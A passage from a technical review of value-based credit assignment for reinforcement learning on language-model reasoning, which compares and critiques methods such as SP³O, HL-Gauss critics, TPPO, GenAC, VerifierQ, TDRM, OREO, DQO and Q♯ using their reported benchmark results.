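Both methods can produce a training baseline that includes the reward it is meant to be compared with, so subtracting the baseline cancels part of the credit. In the nearest-neighbour method, this happens when a prefix's neighbours include other prefixes of the same response. In Numca, if only one response has written a certain set of numbers, the average is that response's own reward, and the tokens that follow get zero credit regardless of their quality. GRPO's average also includes the response's own reward, but this is harmless because it shrinks all credits in a group by the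 same factor.

Reducing the value error by about a fifth to a third raised accuracy after training by only roughly one point. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, the strong critic-free method that VAPO was also compared with, and trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On four Qwen3 models, it changed by +2.3, −0.4, +1.3 and +1.5 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5% with Numca, compared with 54.1% with GRPO, but its AIME score was slightly lower.

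### Training the critic at fewer positions

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* assumes the opposite, that the outcomes contain enough information but training the critic at every token obscures it. Its method, SP³O (Sparse PPO), applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update stays the same. The variance penalty covers only three or four predictions, and far fewer gradients are nearly identical.

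| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |

The repair needs no extra sampling or labels, and it made the critic more accurate about changes within a response. After subtracting each response's average, the squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Training applied the loss at exactly those points, however, so these reductions are little evidence of accuracy on the tokens in between. On two selected problems, the new critic followed the measured values more closely over the whole response.

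Varying the number of training positions supports the idea of redundant gradients. Three, four or eight positions worked well, while 16 and 64 brought performance back down towards ordinary PPO. Redundancy is a weaker explanation for why the choice of positions matters. Three random positions gave 36.59, slightly worse than training at every token. The closest two of three random positions are on average an eighth of the response apart, so nearly identical gradients can't account for a loss of nine points.

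Random positions may often miss the end of a response. Removing the 95% point lowered accuracy from 45.57 to 44.10 and raised a measure of repetitive text from 1.12 to 18.33. Missing the end could therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

### Classification instead of regression

Squared error gives a critic the right target, but the critic may have trouble learning it. *Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the target but changes the loss to cross-entropy. The critic divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. Training moves these probabilities toward a narrow bell curve around the outcome, an encoding called HL-Gauss. PPO then uses the mean of the predicted distribution as an ordinary value estimate.

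In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained and then attempted each problem in five competition benchmarks 256 times. The pass@256 score counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Critic | Average accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins, right and wrong | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| Many bins, outcome placed in one (one-hot) | 14.86 | 43.55 |
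| Many bins, outcome split between two neighbours (two-hot) | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| Many bins, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

The two-bin and one-hot critics had lower average accuracy than ordinary PPO, so classification alone doesn't produce the gain. All the classification critics improved pass@256, which is very sensitive to problems the model rarely solves.

The 2.7-point difference in the average between one-hot and two-hot is suspiciously large. These runs used λ = 1, so every target was exactly 0 or 1, and the two encodings could differ only in how they divided that target between adjacent bins. Chance variation between runs may therefore be nearly as large as HL-Gauss's gain of 2.9 points. However, HL-Gauss also raised average accuracy from 15.33 to 17.18 with Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 44.91 to 47.13 on questions that a model answers using a search engine.

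It's also doubtful that HL-Gauss restores credit for single steps, since all prefixes of a response still share one target. But it clearly improves calibration. On prefixes from which the policy succeeded less than half the time, the Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, fell from 0.296 with the squared-error critic to 0.121 with HL-Gauss.

On AIME 2024, the squared-error critic gave failed responses an average credit of −0.597 and successful ones +0.227, while HL-Gauss gave them about −0.46 and +0.46. Credit at λ = 1 is the outcome minus the prediction, so the squared-error critic predicted about 0.60 on average in failed responses and 0.77 in successful ones, while HL-Gauss predicted about 0.46 and 0.54. The HL-Gauss predictions are less inflated, but they differ less between successful and failed responses. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would balance the credits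 perfectly, although *Start Classifying* presents the balanced credits as an improvement.

### Adding up the evidence

An ordinary critic predicts each prefix's value from scratch, although credit depends on how values change. In *TPPO* (Tracking-Value PPO), Wang and colleagues build the changes into the critic, starting from Bayes' rule. Write $V_t$ for the true value at prefix $s_t$. After the policy writes token $a_t$, the probabilities of success and failure are

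$$V_{t+1} = \frac{V_t \Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad 1 - V_{t+1} = \frac{(1-V_t)\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the shared denominator and leaves the odds of success:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t} \times \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With logit(V) = log(V/(1 − V)), known as the log-odds,

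$$\text{logit}\, V_{t+1} - \text{logit}\, V_t = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

Each token thus adds a fixed amount of evidence, which depends on how much more common it is in successful continuations than in failed ones. In the integer problem, the sound first step raises the odds of success from 1 to 9, so it must be nine times as common among successes. The blunder lowers them from 9 to 1/9, so it must be 81 times as common among failures. In log-odds, the two steps contribute +2.2 and −4.4.

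TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each prefix and adds them up:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right)$$

The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The critic trains with cross-entropy on the final outcome, as an ordinary classifier would, and nothing tells it the right size of any single increment. The identity holds for true values and doesn't guarantee that the learned increments are correct. The sum does change how the critic learns, because an increment affects every later prediction. For a response of $T$ tokens, its gradient is

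$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T} (\hat V_t - R)$$

This takes no extra sampling, and the reported gains are among the largest for any critic repair.

| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 8 responses per prompt | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 8 responses per prompt | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1 response per prompt | 37.4 | – | 44.9 |
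| Qwen3-4B, 1 response per prompt | 54.0 | – | 64.1 |

TPPO also helped with programming. On LiveCodeBench, PPO lowered a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%. TPPO's lead over GRPO was much smaller on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where TPPO scored 19.88 and GRPO scored 19.03.

### Why TPPO gains so much

The critic's accuracy improved far less than these benchmark scores. In Wang and colleagues' frozen-policy comparison, the ordinary critic with cross-entropy loss predicted the direction of change correctly in 50.70% of intervals (95% confidence interval 49.29% to 52.13%). TPPO's critic reached 52.71% with the same loss (51.67% to 53.77%), so the confidence intervals overlap. Counting only changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.14% and 53.94%. An improvement of two or three percentage points seems too small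 to explain benchmark gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points.

During full training, TPPO's lead on this measure grew to between 4 and 7 points. Its lead seems much larger on another measure in the paper, which compares the sign of each credit with the sign of a reference credit based on 128 sampled continuations. On that measure, TPPO was ahead by 15 to 20 points from the second checkpoint on.

This second measure depends very little on individual steps. At λ = 1 the credit is $R - \hat V_t$, so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives positive credit to a right answer and negative credit to a wrong one. The reference credit has the same sign unless all 128 continuations matched the actual outcome. In that case it is zero, and the comparison counts any nonzero credit as an error. A policy therefore scores worse if it has more prefixes from which it always succeeds or always fails.

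Wang and colleagues don't report how common such prefixes were, but the share of intervals with no measured change is a good proxy. The table lists that share next to TPPO's lead in sign accuracy.

| Training step | No change, PPO (%) | No change, TPPO (%) | Difference | TPPO's lead in sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.5 | 30.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 41.3 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 46.6 | 31.8 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
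| 400 | 52.5 | 32.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 51.4 | 32.4 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns are nearly the same at every checkpoint. The lead in sign accuracy probably reflects a difference between the policies, since the outcome of PPO's responses was more often settled partway through. Some of the rest may come from PPO's critic predicting values below 0 or above 1, which TPPO's formula rules out.

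The table suggests that steadier training is one explanation for TPPO's benchmark gains. Its gradients were smaller, and the policy's output lost variety more slowly. At λ = 1, where a critic affects only noise and clipping, the overall level of its predictions may matter more than their small rises and falls. On AIME responses, TPPO's values were closer to the measured ones at every position tested. The cross-entropy loss also contributed. An ordinary critic with this loss did better than standard PPO but worse than TPPO, and TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

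TPPO's critic may also have learned to use length. Wang and colleagues report that its first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the critic predicted about 0.49 at the prompt, whatever the problem. Later increments averaged −0.00054, which adds up to −2.7 over 5,000 tokens and lowers the prediction to 0.06. If long responses usually fail, the critic could sensibly predict this without understanding any step. The increments had a standard deviation of only 0.0021, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 requires a change of −4.4, so a critic with outputs this small can't react sharply to one false line. Training the same critic with only the token's position as input would show how much of the gain comes from length.

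A weak PPO baseline could also explain TPPO's gain. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model and tested it on the same seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored about the same in both papers (23.6 and 23.1), but ordinary PPO reached 48.5 there, higher than TPPO's 45.9. The training problems differed, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, the 11-point gap between the two papers' PPO runs is larger than TPPO's gain over its own PPO baseline.

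TPPO may still assign better credit to steps. Counting only the direction of each change treats a fall of 0.07 the same as a fall of 0.99, so TPPO could be detecting a few decisive errors that barely affect the percentage. Wang and colleagues also tried λ = 0 for the policy, where all credit before the last segment comes from changes in the critic's predictions, and TPPO still outperformed PPO. This result is better evidence of useful step-level information than the signs of the credits.

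### A critic that reasons before it scores

The remaining possible cause is that critics do too little computation. Shan and colleagues tested whether larger critics predict better, using Qwen3-8B-Base as a frozen policy. They trained ordinary critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tuned the training for each size, and repeated every setup with ten random seeds. The test covered 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations per prefix. Average errors were similar at all sizes, but errors varied sharply between seeds at every size.

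Shan and colleagues had predicted that a larger critic wouldn't help, arguing that a single pass may allow too little sequential computation. A larger network doesn't remove that limit, but theorists have shown that writing out intermediate text does, so a critic that reasons in text might succeed.

The experiment is consistent with this argument but gives it little support. The theorem describes how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size, so it does not limit what a 14-billion-parameter critic can do with a particular 2,000-token solution. It also concerns the values of the best possible policy, whereas a critic predicts the success of the current policy.

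The critics' errors differed widely between seeds, which suggests that the critics weren't training reliably. If they had reached the limit of what their architecture can express, different seeds should have ended up near the same error. Critics of all sizes also learned from the same kind of noisy outcomes, which may have held them back equally.

The alternative that Shan and colleagues propose is GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), whose critic is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. It works as follows:

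1. Cut each response into segments of about 120 tokens.
2. At each boundary, show the critic the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and its recent average reward.
3. Let the critic write about 300 tokens of reasoning and finish with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the value $\hat v$.
4. Reward the critic with $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, which on average is highest when $\hat v$ is as close as possible to the true chance of success.

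Before this training, the critic learns the format by imitating assessments from GPT-5. GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained GenAC critic. Shan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 lacking enough information about the particular policy. Removing the information about the policy's size and average reward raised the GenAC critic's error to 0.058.

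GenAC's critic was clearly better at telling steps apart. Shan and colleagues tested this by sampling several possible segments for each problem, measuring each segment's value with 32 continuations, and checking how often each critic chose the best one.

| Candidates | Guessing (%) | Ordinary critic (%) | GenAC critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

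The critic's advantage over an ordinary critic was also larger on unfamiliar problems. Its squared error was 20% lower on problems like those in its training data and about 50% lower on AIME 2024 and graduate-level science questions. An ordinary critic may rely more on surface features of its training set. These results support giving critics more computation, even if the theorem doesn't show that it's necessary. GenAC's critic also has a fixed limit, since it can't write more than 1,024 tokens, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theory and their method.

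The policy improved only modestly. After 200 training steps, GenAC averaged 51.90 on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 49.96 over three runs and VC-PPO averaged 50.85, with a best run of 51.23. GenAC had a single run, and its one-point lead over VC-PPO is only slightly larger than the spread among the VC-PPO runs.

The methods also used different amounts of computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needed 4.5 times as much as GRPO and 2.1 times as much as VC-PPO, including the preparation of the critics, so GRPO could have trained more than four times as long with the same computation. GenAC's lead was still growing when training stopped. Using longer segments or training the critic on only some of its assessments would reduce the computation GenAC needs, but Shan and colleagues leave that tuning to later work.

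### Showing the critic the answer

The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Researchers first tried this in simulated robotics, and Venkatraman and colleagues brought it to language models in *Le Critique*. Their *privileged value function* takes the partial response and extra information $z$, such as the correct answer, as input.

If the extra information given to the critic doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to write, the critic's prediction is still an ordinary baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient at λ = 1. The answer key, other responses to the same problem, and those responses' rewards all meet this condition. The response's own later tokens and final reward don't, because they depend on the current token. Numca and Hista can violate the condition when they use a response's own reward to judge it.

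Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in four setups, with two or three seeds each. They compared the privileged critic with an ordinary critic and, in setups that had a group of responses, with the group average.

| Task | Responses per prompt | What the critic also sees |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 1 | The correct answer |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 8 | The correct answer |
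| Predicting a program's input or output | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid |

The privileged critic produced the highest training reward on all four tasks. On the program task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group-average baseline, and the privileged critic beat both. That result may have little to do with crediting single steps, because the rewards the privileged critic sees for the other three responses mainly indicate how hard the problem is. A critic that only averaged those rewards would already match the group-average baseline.

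Sudoku showed the largest gain, which may help explain why ordinary critics struggle. The starting grid already determines the solution, so giving the critic the solved grid adds no information and leaves the true values unchanged. The critic just no longer has to solve the puzzle. It can spot a wrong cell immediately, while an ordinary critic would have to work out that the grid can no longer be completed. This supports Shan and colleagues' view that computation is part of the problem. Giving the critic the answer also takes much less computation than having it write hundreds of tokens at every step.

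A privileged critic can still be inaccurate, especially early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore also propose TETHER, which mixes the average reward of the other responses, $\bar R_{\text{others}}$, with the critic's prediction:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\, V_\phi(s_t)$$

The method sets ρ to the value that best predicts the final rewards. If the critic is useless, ρ falls towards 0 and the method becomes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. As the critic improves, ρ rises and credit starts to differ between steps of a response.

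## Q-learning on reasoning steps from recorded solutions

A PPO critic predicts how well the current policy will do, so it needs new responses whenever the policy changes. Sampling them takes a lot of compute, but developers already have many old solutions, both right and wrong, from different models. Q-learning, another classical value method, can learn from these regardless of which policy produced them, because it estimates how well the best policy would do.

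### The update and its obstacles

Suppose step $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. Q-learning moves its estimate for that step towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning updates a step's value using the best next step, even if the recorded solution took a worse one. The early steps of a solution that ends badly can therefore still receive credit, as long as another recorded solution continues better from the same point. Researchers call this *stitching*.

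Stitching works well in a maze because different routes cross, but it is much harder in text because responses never reach the same state again once they diverge. Suppose one recorded answer to the integer problem has the sound first step followed by the blunder, and another has a clumsy first step followed by a correct list. A table of values couldn't combine the sound first step with the correct list, because the two answers share no state after the first step. A network could, but only if it treats the two openings as nearly the same state.

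The maximum is also hard to compute because at every state it covers all Vⁿ possible n-token steps from a vocabulary of size V.

Even an approximate maximum tends to be too high. Suppose 20 candidate steps are each worth 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.69, and the update passes this inflated number back to the previous step. A program that learns by acting would try the overrated step and find that it does worse than estimated, but a program learning from a fixed set of recordings can't make this check, and most possible sentences never appear in the recordings. *VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) reports this overestimation in early tests, where changing one critical token to a wrong one could raise a step's estimated value above that of the correct version.

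Bootstrapping makes this training unstable for the same reasons it does in PPO at low λ. Learning from other policies' data makes this worse because training doesn't test the network's value estimates in the states its own choices would reach.

Q-learning on text has a further problem that computing the maximum more accurately wouldn't solve. Almost any unfinished answer has some continuation that reaches the right result, if only by correcting the mistake and starting again. After the blunder in the integer problem, the best continuation is therefore certain to succeed, although the model finds a successful one only 10% of the time. With a reward only at the end and no discounting, the true maximum is 1 at nearly every prefix, so it doesn't distinguish the blunder from the sound step. Q-learning on text is useful only if the maximum is restricted to continuations that a model might plausibly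 write.

### Implicit and conservative Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning restricts the maximum to recorded steps. It trains a separate value network $V_\psi$ with a lopsided squared error, a method called *expectile regression*:

$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[L_2^\tau\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\big)\right], \qquad L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of recordings, and $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the value settles at the average of the recorded steps' Q-values. A higher τ penalises $V_\psi$ more for being too low than for being too high, so it moves towards the best recorded step. If two equally common next steps are worth 1 and 0.1, the value is 0.55 at τ = 0.5, 0.91 at τ = 0.9 and 0.991 at τ = 0.99. The update then uses $V_\psi(s')$ in place of the maximum. (If a prefix has only one recorded next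 step, as most long prefixes do, τ makes no difference unless the network pools similar prefixes.)

Conservative Q-learning deals with overestimation by adding a penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\sum_a \big(\mu(a\mid s) - \hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

The distribution μ favours steps that the policy being learned would choose, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of recorded steps, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the values of the steps μ favours and raises those of recorded steps, so a step with a high estimated value but no support in the data loses value.

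ILQL, by Snell and colleagues, first applied implicit Q-learning to language models. It treated each token in a dialogue as an action and used the learned values to adjust the model's token probabilities during generation. ArCHer later estimated values for whole utterances, but Qi and colleagues point out that its value network has to process the utterances one at a time.

### VerifierQ

VerifierQ, from October 2024, applied both methods to steps of mathematical reasoning. It trains a *verifier*, a model that scores finished solutions so that a system can choose the best of many. A special token marks the end of each step, and the Q-value is the verifier's probability of writing "+" rather than "−" at that token. The network scores every step in a single pass, and Qi and colleagues estimated that this made training about ten times faster than scoring steps separately.

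They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on Math-Shepherd, a dataset of solutions whose step labels come from sampled continuations. The verifier first trained for one pass as an ordinary process reward model. Qi and colleagues then switched to two new losses:

$$L_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac12\big(R + \gamma V_\psi(s')\big) - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

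$$L_{\text{CQL}}(\psi) = \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[L_2^{\tau_1}(Q_{\hat\theta} - V_\psi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_\beta}\left[L_2^{\tau_2}(Q_\theta - V_\psi)\right]\right)$$

In these losses, $R$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $Q_{\hat\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-network.

A separate model wrote 256 answers to each question in the GSM8K test set and to each of 500 MATH questions. The verifier scored each answer by its lowest-scoring step. VerifierQ chose better answers than the process reward model on both datasets. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because a second pass made the process reward model worse. On MATH, however, every verifier did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Qi and colleagues suggest that the 1.1-billion-parameter model was too small. The paper also claims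 that VerifierQ beat majority voting on both datasets, but its specific comment on MATH contradicts this.

Q-learning alone didn't produce VerifierQ's gain. A version without the conservative term performed about as well as the process reward model on GSM8K, and implicit Q-learning alone also fell short of the full method. The results depended heavily on τ₁, with 0.3 working best on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH. Qi and colleagues appear to have compared these settings on the same questions used for the main results, so some of VerifierQ's lead may come from choosing the setting that scored best on those questions.

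### What VerifierQ's values mean

VerifierQ halves the usual Q-learning target to keep it below 1. The network outputs a probability, which can't exceed 1, but with a reward of 1 for every correct step, the usual target could reach 1.99. Rewarding only the final answer would have avoided this problem.

Qi and colleagues prove that the halved update converges. With γ = 0.99, each application shrinks the largest difference between two sets of Q-values to at most 0.495 of its previous size. It doesn't converge to a probability of success, though. If the recorded steps are the only options, repeated substitution gives

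$$Q_t = \tfrac12\left(R_t + 0.495\,R_{t+1} + 0.495^2\,R_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

This update mostly averages the labels of a few neighbouring steps. A label five steps ahead has a weight of only about 1.5%, so the update carries little information back from the end of a long solution, as Q-learning was supposed to do. The labels already reflect what happened in continuations to the end, so averaging them doesn't make the estimates account for more of the solution.

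The values near the end of a solution depend on what follows the last step, which the paper doesn't specify. If nothing follows, the last three steps of a perfect solution get about 0.87, 0.75 and 0.50, while steps far from the end get about 0.99. If the last step's target is its label, all the steps get about 0.99 or 1. In the first case, the verifier can still rank solutions, since a perfect one scores 0.50 and one with a wrong last step scores 0. But the last step would always have the lowest score in a perfect solution, so the ranking would depend largely on that step.

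In the printed algorithm, both parts of the conservative term use the same recorded steps, so the term is never computed on the unrecorded text whose values it is meant to lower. If the Q-network and its slowly updated copy agree, the two parts also largely cancel. With τ₁ = 0.3, τ₂ = 0.9 and $u = Q - V$, what remains is −0.6u² when V is below Q and +0.6u² when it is above. Minimising this pushes V down in both cases, limited only by the lowest value the network can output.

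If that lowest value is 0, the target for Q becomes R/2. The verifier would then learn half of each step's label, which would rank solutions in the same order as the labels. This may not have happened, because the slow copy differs somewhat from the Q-network and V may not reach its lowest value during training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two parts can become negative and make the values too pessimistic. Plotting V over training would show whether the verifier still used information from later steps.

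VerifierQ halves its targets, which also weakens the paper's evidence on overestimation. The test replaced important tokens in a solution with wrong ones, and VerifierQ gave these lower values than the process reward model did. Halving the targets may lower the values of correct tokens too, so the gap between correct and wrong tokens is more informative than the values of wrong tokens alone.

### Temporal differences without the maximum

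Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, kept bootstrapping but dropped the search for the best next step. They trained a process reward model whose target combines the rewards for the next $n$ steps with its own prediction after them:

$$\tilde v_t = \text{clamp}_{[0,1]}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V_\phi(s_{t+n})\right)$$

Clamping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Zhang and colleagues wanted TDRM's scores to change smoothly from step to step. The average gap between its predictions and their one-step targets was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for an ordinary process reward model. But a smoother model isn't necessarily more accurate, because one false step can lower the true value from 0.9 to 0.1.

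With the printed settings, bootstrapping also has little effect on the targets. Depending on its length, a correct step gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a wrong step gets one between −10 and 0. With n = 1, the target for a correct step is therefore always clamped to 1. The target for a wrong step is 0 unless the step is at least about 80% as long as the longest one. These targets are almost the same as ordinary right-or-wrong labels. With n = 3, an error usually also sets the targets of the two preceding steps to 0.

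When TDRM chose the best of 1,024 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, it got 58.4% right, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary process reward model, a difference of 11 problems. With answers from a Llama model, TDRM did better than the ordinary model when choosing from 1,024 answers but worse when choosing from 128.

Zhang and colleagues also used TDRM to train policies, in eight model variants of up to nine billion parameters. They mixed its score near the end of each response with the verifiable reward and used the result as the reward in GRPO. A weight of 0.2 on the TDRM score worked best. Because each response still had a single reward, all its tokens received the same credit, so the experiment doesn't test whether TDRM can assign credit to individual steps.

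The mixed reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 44.9 to 47.6. Nearly all of that gain came from four more correct answers on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Scores rose on two of the other four benchmarks and fell on two.

### Using the language model as the Q-function

Other researchers changed the training objective so that the maximum disappears. The policy maximises its reward minus β times its KL divergence from a *reference model*, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For this objective, the best policy $\pi^*$ and its value $V^*$ satisfy an equation at every step:

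$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the step's advantage under the new objective, so the change in a step's probability measures how good the step is. Because the equation holds for every possible step, including bad ones, training can enforce it on recorded solutions without searching for a maximum.

The new objective also solves the problem of optimal values that are 1 almost everywhere. With a right-or-wrong reward at the end, and $p$ as the reference model's chance of success from a prefix,

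$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

At β = 0.1, the integer problem has values of 0.931 at the prompt, 0.989 after the sound step and 0.770 after the blunder. By the previous equation, the best policy writes the sound step 1.8 times as often as the reference model does and the blunder one fifth as often. Each factor is the success probability after the step divided by the success probability at the prompt, 0.9/0.5 for the sound step and 0.1/0.5 for the blunder.

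Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, train a policy and a value network to satisfy this equation. Their method, OREO, sums the equation from each prefix to the end of the response, so every target includes the actual outcome. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, use a similar pair of losses in their method, DQO. Both groups compare their methods with simpler ways of using recorded solutions.

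| MATH accuracy (%) | OREO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B | DQO, Gemma 7B | DQO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.5 | 46.8 | 17.0 | 58.6 |
| Imitating correct solutions only | 50.3 | 47.2 | 21.7 | 71.4 |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses | 49.2 | 47.2 | 23.2 | 68.2 |
| DRO, with one value per prompt | – | – | 24.6 | 66.9 |
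| OREO or DQO | 52.5 | 49.2 | 24.9 | 74.2 |

Both methods beat imitation by two to three points, so the failed solutions contained useful information. OREO's lead was larger in ALFWorld, the household simulation, where its success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 79.1%, compared with 68.7% for imitation.

It's less clear how much of the improvement came from values for individual steps. In OREO's experiments, treating each token or each reasoning step as an action worked about equally well, and both worked better than treating the whole response as one action. DQO becomes DRO when the whole response is a single action, and DQO scored more than seven points higher than DRO on the model with long reasoning. But DQO also reweighted the recordings to resemble the current policy's responses. On Gemma, removing this correction from the policy's loss lowered GSM8K scores by about four points or more,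 so the correction may account for part of DQO's lead over DRO. It also shows that DQO's performance depends on who wrote the recordings.

Both papers include examples in which the value falls at a mistake, unlike the flat PPO critics described earlier. In a word problem about baseball cards, DQO's value dropped from 0.67 to 0.10 when the model wrote a false equation. The problem came from the training set, but memorising the failed outcome would have made the value low from the start. In an OREO example, the value network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 at a wrong sum, while the policy's probabilities changed much less than required by the equation that training is meant to satisfy. On a harder problem, the value network scored the correct step higher, but the policy didn't. Training had satisfied the equation only approximately, and the policy hadn't learned everything the value network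 had. These are selected examples, and neither paper measures accuracy over many steps.

DQO worked best with λ = 1, where its targets used the full outcome. Lowering λ to 0.95 reduced Gemma's GSM8K accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2%. OREO uses full outcomes by design. Both OREO and DQO with λ = 1 learn from old solutions, as Q-learning can, but without its usual bootstrapped targets.

### Making logits behave like Q-values

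A language model produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) explains why training these logits directly as Q-values works poorly. Yang and colleagues describe a similar method, Q-SFT, which turns Q-learning into a modified form of supervised training.

A pretrained model's logits are a poor starting point for Q-learning. Q-values have a fixed overall level, but ordinary training never determines the level of the logits, because adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The logits therefore violate the Q-learning equation even if every reward is zero, and training starts by changing the model for no benefit. ShiQ removes this error by learning differences from the reference model's logits, and it needs no extra value network. It also sums the equation over many tokens,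 because a one-step loss carries the final reward back only one token per update. Its tests covered human preferences and multi-turn function calling, so they don't show whether it works for mathematical reasoning.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trained a Q-function for mathematical reasoning on Math-Shepherd data, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the Q-function alone chose the tokens, the output often degenerated into repeated tokens. Using the Q-function only to train a separate policy brought consistent gains over supervised training.

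### Steering a model without training it

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, leave the language model unchanged and train a second, smaller one to guide it. The formula for $V^*$ depends only on the reference model's chance of success, so the small model can learn from final outcomes by ordinary classification. Its target stays fixed because the reference model never changes. The procedure has four parts:

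1. Let the guided model write up to a random point.
2. Let the reference model finish the response without guidance.
3. Train the small model to predict whether the answer is right.
4. Use its predictions to reweight the 20 most likely next tokens during generation.

Earlier methods of this kind reweight tokens by $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the token's chance of success. At β = 0.1, this favours a token with $p = 0.9$ over one with $p = 0.1$ by a factor of about 3,000, but the correct factor for the KL objective is 9. The Q♯ models stayed much closer to the reference model and were more accurate.

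One-billion-parameter guides raised Llama 3 8B's score from 69.1% to 78.4% on GSM8K and from 25.4% to 27.1% on MATH. They also helped 70-billion-parameter models on MATH, though not on every measure.

| Model and measure on MATH (%) | No guide | 1-billion-parameter guide | 3-billion-parameter guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, one answer | 45.6 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, majority of eight | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
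| Llama 3.1 70B, one answer | 60.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, majority of eight | 69.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 |

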